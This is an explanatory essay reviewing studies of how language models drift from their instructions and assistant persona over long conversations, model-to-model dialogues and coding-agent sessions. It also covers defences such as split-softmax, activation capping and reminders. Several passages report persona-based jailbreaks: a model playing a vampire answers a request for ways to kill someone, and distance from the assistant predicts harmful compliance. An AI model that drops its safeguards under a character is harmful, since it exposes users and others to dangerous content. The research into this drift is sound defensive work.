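Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message each per round. Each copy had its own system prompt from a set of 100, such as an instruction to always reply in French. Afterwards, they replaced the partner's message in each round with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program, which for the French instruction estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

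Across 200 conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's, which it had never seen. If the partner was told to be joyful, for instance, the context filled up with joyful messages, and the model started to sound joyful too. People in conversation also pick up each other's manner, so a faithful simulation of dialogue would show some of this, but it wouldn't usually abandon an instruction to speak French.

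The team suspects that attention is the cause. In one attention head of the 7-billion-parameter version, they measured the share of attention weight on the system prompt. It stayed roughly level while the model was writing a message and dropped sharply each time the partner sent a new one. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that a language model continuing a text is like a chatbot writing a single message. If they are right, a base model should follow its opening more consistently than a chatbot follows its instructions, as long as the opening stays in the context window. But they measured only one head in 12 conversations, and attention and obedience could fall together without one causing the other.

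Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power k below one and scales down the rest. With k at 0.5, a share of 5% becomes 22%. Split-softmax worked better early in a conversation, but repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages worked better later. Both methods lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge exam, and stronger settings lowered it further.

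### Falling back to the default

Eight rounds is short, and two chatbots can pull each other out of character. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by running conversations of more than 100 rounds and fixing the user's messages in advance. Seven tuned models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000. In some dialogues, the user interviewed the character about itself. In others, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe, with requests that real people had sent to chatbots.

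The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from the beginning to the end, and asked the model test questions after each cut. This shows how the same model answers the same question after different amounts of history.

The characters weakened in both kinds of dialogue, but more when the user wanted help, even after the team controlled for the number of tokens. A request for a recipe, for example, gives a model playing Gaston little opportunity to show his character, and its neutral answer then becomes part of the context for the next one. On questions about the character itself, however, both kinds of dialogue weakened the character equally.

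The models drifted towards the way they behave with no assigned character. Their scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and closer to the default's. There were 41% fewer detectable word patterns separating in-character answers from default ones at the end of the dialogues than at the start. Refusals also came back. At the start of a conversation, Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, answered a request for painful ways to kill someone, but it refused the same request after 102 rounds.

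Larger models lost less of the character, though even the largest lost some. Another language model gave most of the scores, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with one author's on 250 samples (Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

When a base model loses track of its narrator, it presumably continues as whatever author the recent text suggests, since it has no assistant persona to return to. Even the tuned model in the *Typhoon* experiment mostly drifted into other fiction, probably because nobody in the text was asking for help.

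### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured the distance from the default character inside the network. They studied tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions as each of 275 characters, with five different prompts per character. For every character, the researchers averaged the activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes at each token, over the answers that were in character. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers. Then

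Assistant Axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation over all the characters

To place a new answer on the axis, one multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in the axis and adds the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers (real ones have thousands), and the average was (4, 1) for the assistant and (1, 5) for the characters. Subtracting the characters' average from the assistant's gives an axis of (3, −4), or (0.6, −0.8) after scaling its length to one. The assistant's average then scores 1.6, the characters' average scores −3.4, and an answer with an activation of (2, 3) scores −1.2, a little under halfway from the characters to the assistant.

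The axis nearly coincides with the main way the characters differ from one another, with bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The order was very similar in all three models.

The team then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

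The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. Messages within a conversation resemble one another, so these two influences are hard to separate fully. But if the conclusion is right, much of this drift happens because the conversation moves to subjects that an assistant's manner doesn't suit. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models in place. The messages that moved them most pressed them to describe their inner experience, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional pain. A confidant's or a poet's prose suits these messages better than a reviewer's or consultant's.

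Qwen could also move back toward the assistant end. The researchers told it to play a broker of illegal financial tips, which put it far from that end, and then asked it a series of ordinary how-to questions. It moved back to the normal range, where it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

Across many characters, models that were further from the assistant on the first turn complied more often with a harmful request on the second. Distance isn't harmful in itself, though, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant and the demon gives more harmful answers.

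To keep a model from drifting, the team used activation capping, which sets a minimum score on the axis and changes an activation only if its score is lower. With a minimum of 0, the answer at (2, 3) would move to (2.72, 2.04). On prompts that use a character to extract harmful answers, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests.

When the base version of Gemma read the tuned version's answers, the main differences between characters were nearly identical to those in the tuned version, so pretraining seems to have produced them already. Pushing two base models along the axis found in their tuned versions also made them complete "My job is to" more often with the work of a therapist or consultant and less often with a religious purpose. These completions had at most 512 tokens, too few to show whether a base model moves along the axis in a long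 text.

### Agreeing with the description and with oneself

A character can contradict its description while remaining consistent with itself. Suppose the description says that Bridget is afraid of the sea, but in her third line she mentions that she used to race yachts, and she talks about sailing in 8 of her 20 lines. Her lines are consistent with each other, but 40% of them conflict with the description.

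Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, scored these two kinds of consistency separately. Small tuned models played people with assigned life stories or conditions in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. A larger model judged each line against the description and every earlier line. The first score is the share of lines that fit the description, and the second is the share that contradict no earlier line. Bridget would score 0.6 and 1.0. The table shows the average scores.

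| Model and role | Fits the description | Fits its own earlier lines |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, open conversation | 0.619 | 0.992 |
| Mistral-7B, open conversation | 0.955 | 0.984 |
| Gemma-2-2B, student | 0.511 | 0.928 |
| Llama-8B, student | 0.824 | 0.800 |
| Llama-8B, mental health patient | 0.657 | 0.681 |

Llama-8B in open conversation is the clearest case of a model staying consistent with its own earlier lines while departing from its assigned description. When the same model played a patient, it did about equally badly on both measures. The judge agreed with human raters on only about 75% of the description ratings in open conversation, compared with 94% for contradictions between lines. The consistency scores are averages over whole conversations, so a low score may reflect a bad start as much as later drift.

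A base model treats a character description and the lines after it alike, as earlier text. A line that contradicts the description therefore becomes evidence for a different character, and later lines may be consistent with that one instead. As a result, a count of contradictions between lines can be low even if the character no longer matches the description.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-8B with the description score as its reward, which raised the score by 59% in open conversation, 38% for patients and 21% for students. Before this training, models playing depressed patients tended to recover after a few turns, so some correction was needed. But human patients sometimes improve and people change their minds, and the researchers acknowledge that their reward may also penalize justified changes.

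Long stories test self-consistency over much longer spans of text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, wrote 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had a language model find contradictory passages and quote them as evidence. GPT-5 made 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one in every 11 stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.520, Qwen3-32B 0.537 and the weakest system 3.664.

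The most common errors were factual errors, such as a changed name or number, and timeline errors. Errors in which a character forgot what they knew or could do were much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.017 of these per 10,000 words, compared with 0.224 factual errors. Without a count for human novels, it isn't clear that any of these rates is unusual. The checking model may also have missed errors.

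The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story. It would have grown faster if each contradiction made the next more likely, but this is only weak evidence against compounding, because stories of different lengths came from different prompts. In two Qwen models, errors tended to occur in passages where the model's predictions were more uncertain than usual. This may be only because names, dates and quantities are hard to predict and easy to contradict.

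### Models talking to each other

When two copies of a model talk, each receives text much like its own, so the conversation is closer to a rollout than a chat with a person is. According to Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, over 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in near-wordless exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state.

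Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such end states in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They represented each message's meaning and style as 384 numbers and subtracted the average for the topic. Conversations between copies of the same model began in about the same region of this space for every model, but each model ended up in its own region.

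To show that these regions are distinct, the researchers divide the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own messages. They treat a ratio above 1 as separation, and the models scored from 1.50 to 4.08. But the distance between two groups of points includes the spread of both, so the ratio is above 1 for any two groups, and it is 2 for groups with the same centre and spread. Only Gemini Flash scored well above 2. The repeated runs are better evidence. Selected models returned to similar regions with three different random seeds, and the models also separated when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposite sides of the debate.

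When different models debated, they became more alike, but some changed more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano was among the most easily influenced.

Because post-training narrows a model's output, one would expect each post-trained model to reach its own end state. Base models have a much wider range of output, so they might end in many different places or in a loop.

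The pull between models depends partly on how the program presents the conversation. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had a model with an assigned persona talk to an adviser. Ordinarily, the record of the conversation uses one fixed set of speaker labels. Their program instead stores who said what and relabels the record for each model, putting its own lines under "self" and the other's under "partner", without changing the words or their order.

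The test covered 50 personas, with three conversations each of up to 20 messages. Before each conversation and at intervals during it, researchers asked the persona about its concerns, emotions and motives, and measured how much the answers changed. Clearer speaker labels reduced the change for all three models tested and, in a check by human raters, eliminated echoing, in which one speaker starts to mirror the other. Some change is legitimate, since good advice should affect how a worried person feels. But the conversation record was identical apart from the labels, so part of the failure was confusion about which speaker the model was supposed to be.

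### Long coding sessions

The longest records come from coding agents, which are tuned models that edit files and run programs over thousands of steps. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 such sessions from volunteers for *CONTEXTECHO*. They copied a session at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language is. The questions were never added to the original session, so they couldn't affect later measurements.

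When asked about its preferences, a fresh assistant tends to answer that it has none, but after a long coding session it may say "Python." A language model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the trained assistant. As a control, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and layout. Drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

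The main comparison tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, at 12 points in the session for all but one model. The table shows average scores for some of these models on five questions about coding.

| Model | After filler | After the real session | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
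| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Drift was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Opus 4.1, which Ding and colleagues describe as a puzzling exception, already scored low after filler and had little of the assistant's manner left to lose. In a later extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 hardly at all.

Across the 57 sessions, drift was present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly afterwards. Sessions with shuffled contents and sessions from unrelated work caused about as much drift, so the models seem to respond to the kind of text they are reading, regardless of its particular history. Most of the 23 models were reading a record that Claude had written, so the main comparison doesn't show how a model changes as it reads its own work.

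The size of the measured drift depends on the judge. In the 57-session test, the primary judge measured an average drift of 0.165 for the main model, Claude Sonnet 5. Judges from five model families disagreed even about the direction of the drift, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The models' rankings varied less across judges than the amounts of drift did.

When a session outgrows the context window, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary, a process developers call compaction. Compaction could plausibly restore the original character by removing the text that displaced it. Over 169 compactions, the drift changed by an average of −0.03, within the ±0.08 range that the team had set in advance as negligible. This rules out a full reset but not a partial one, because 0.08 is about half of the average drift.

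A reminder had a much larger effect. The researchers inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that told the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it a correctly formatted command. Scores rose to near the maximum for almost all models and didn't measurably decay over the stretches they tested. The high scores on questions about preferences are less impressive because the reminder nearly gives away the answers. On other formatting tasks, the reminder improved compliance by 8 percentage points, but a similar exchange that didn't mention the assistant's character worked as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that the reminder is a general reset and doesn't specifically undo drift.

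### The record as evidence about the agent

An agent's context is largely a record of what it has done, and a model that predicts text can use that record to infer what kind of agent is acting, just as it infers an author from a story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system prompt makes it 99% likely that the agent is a careful one, which tests 95% of its edits, and 1% likely that it is a careless one, which tests 60%. If the record shows that four of ten edits went untested, a careless agent is 260 times as likely as a careful one to have produced it. The probability that the agent is careful falls to 28%, and the most likely continuation includes more untested edits.

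A summary changes this evidence. If it mentions only that the agent made ten edits, the probability of a careful agent returns to 99%. If it also mentions that four were untested, the probability stays at 28%. The model usually writes the summary itself, so what it includes partly determines which character continues the work.

No experiment described here measured this inference directly, and a tuned agent's training may keep it testing its edits regardless of what the record contains. But the idea fits the coding results fairly well. A few pages are enough to establish what kind of document a model is reading, so drift would appear early and then level off. A summary of a coding session is still recognisable as part of a coding session, which would explain why compaction doesn't remove the drift.

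The inference should matter more for a base model, which has no trained character to counteract the record. A reminder would also work differently, because a base model would take a line reminding an AI assistant of its role as a sign that the document is a chat log, and could go on to write the user's messages as well as the assistant's. More text in the right voice, like Kang's life stories, should work better than a reminder.

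Deleting the record would restore the original character most thoroughly, but an agent needs it. Ding and colleagues had three models choose the next step at 25 points in software tasks, after either a real Claude session or an equally long session by a GPT model on unrelated work. The models filled in the details of their next command more accurately after the Claude session, but the gain nearly vanished when that session was about a different task. The researchers attribute the gain to the file paths, error messages and code in the record. When they counted unusable commands as failures, the gain was statistically significant for only one model.
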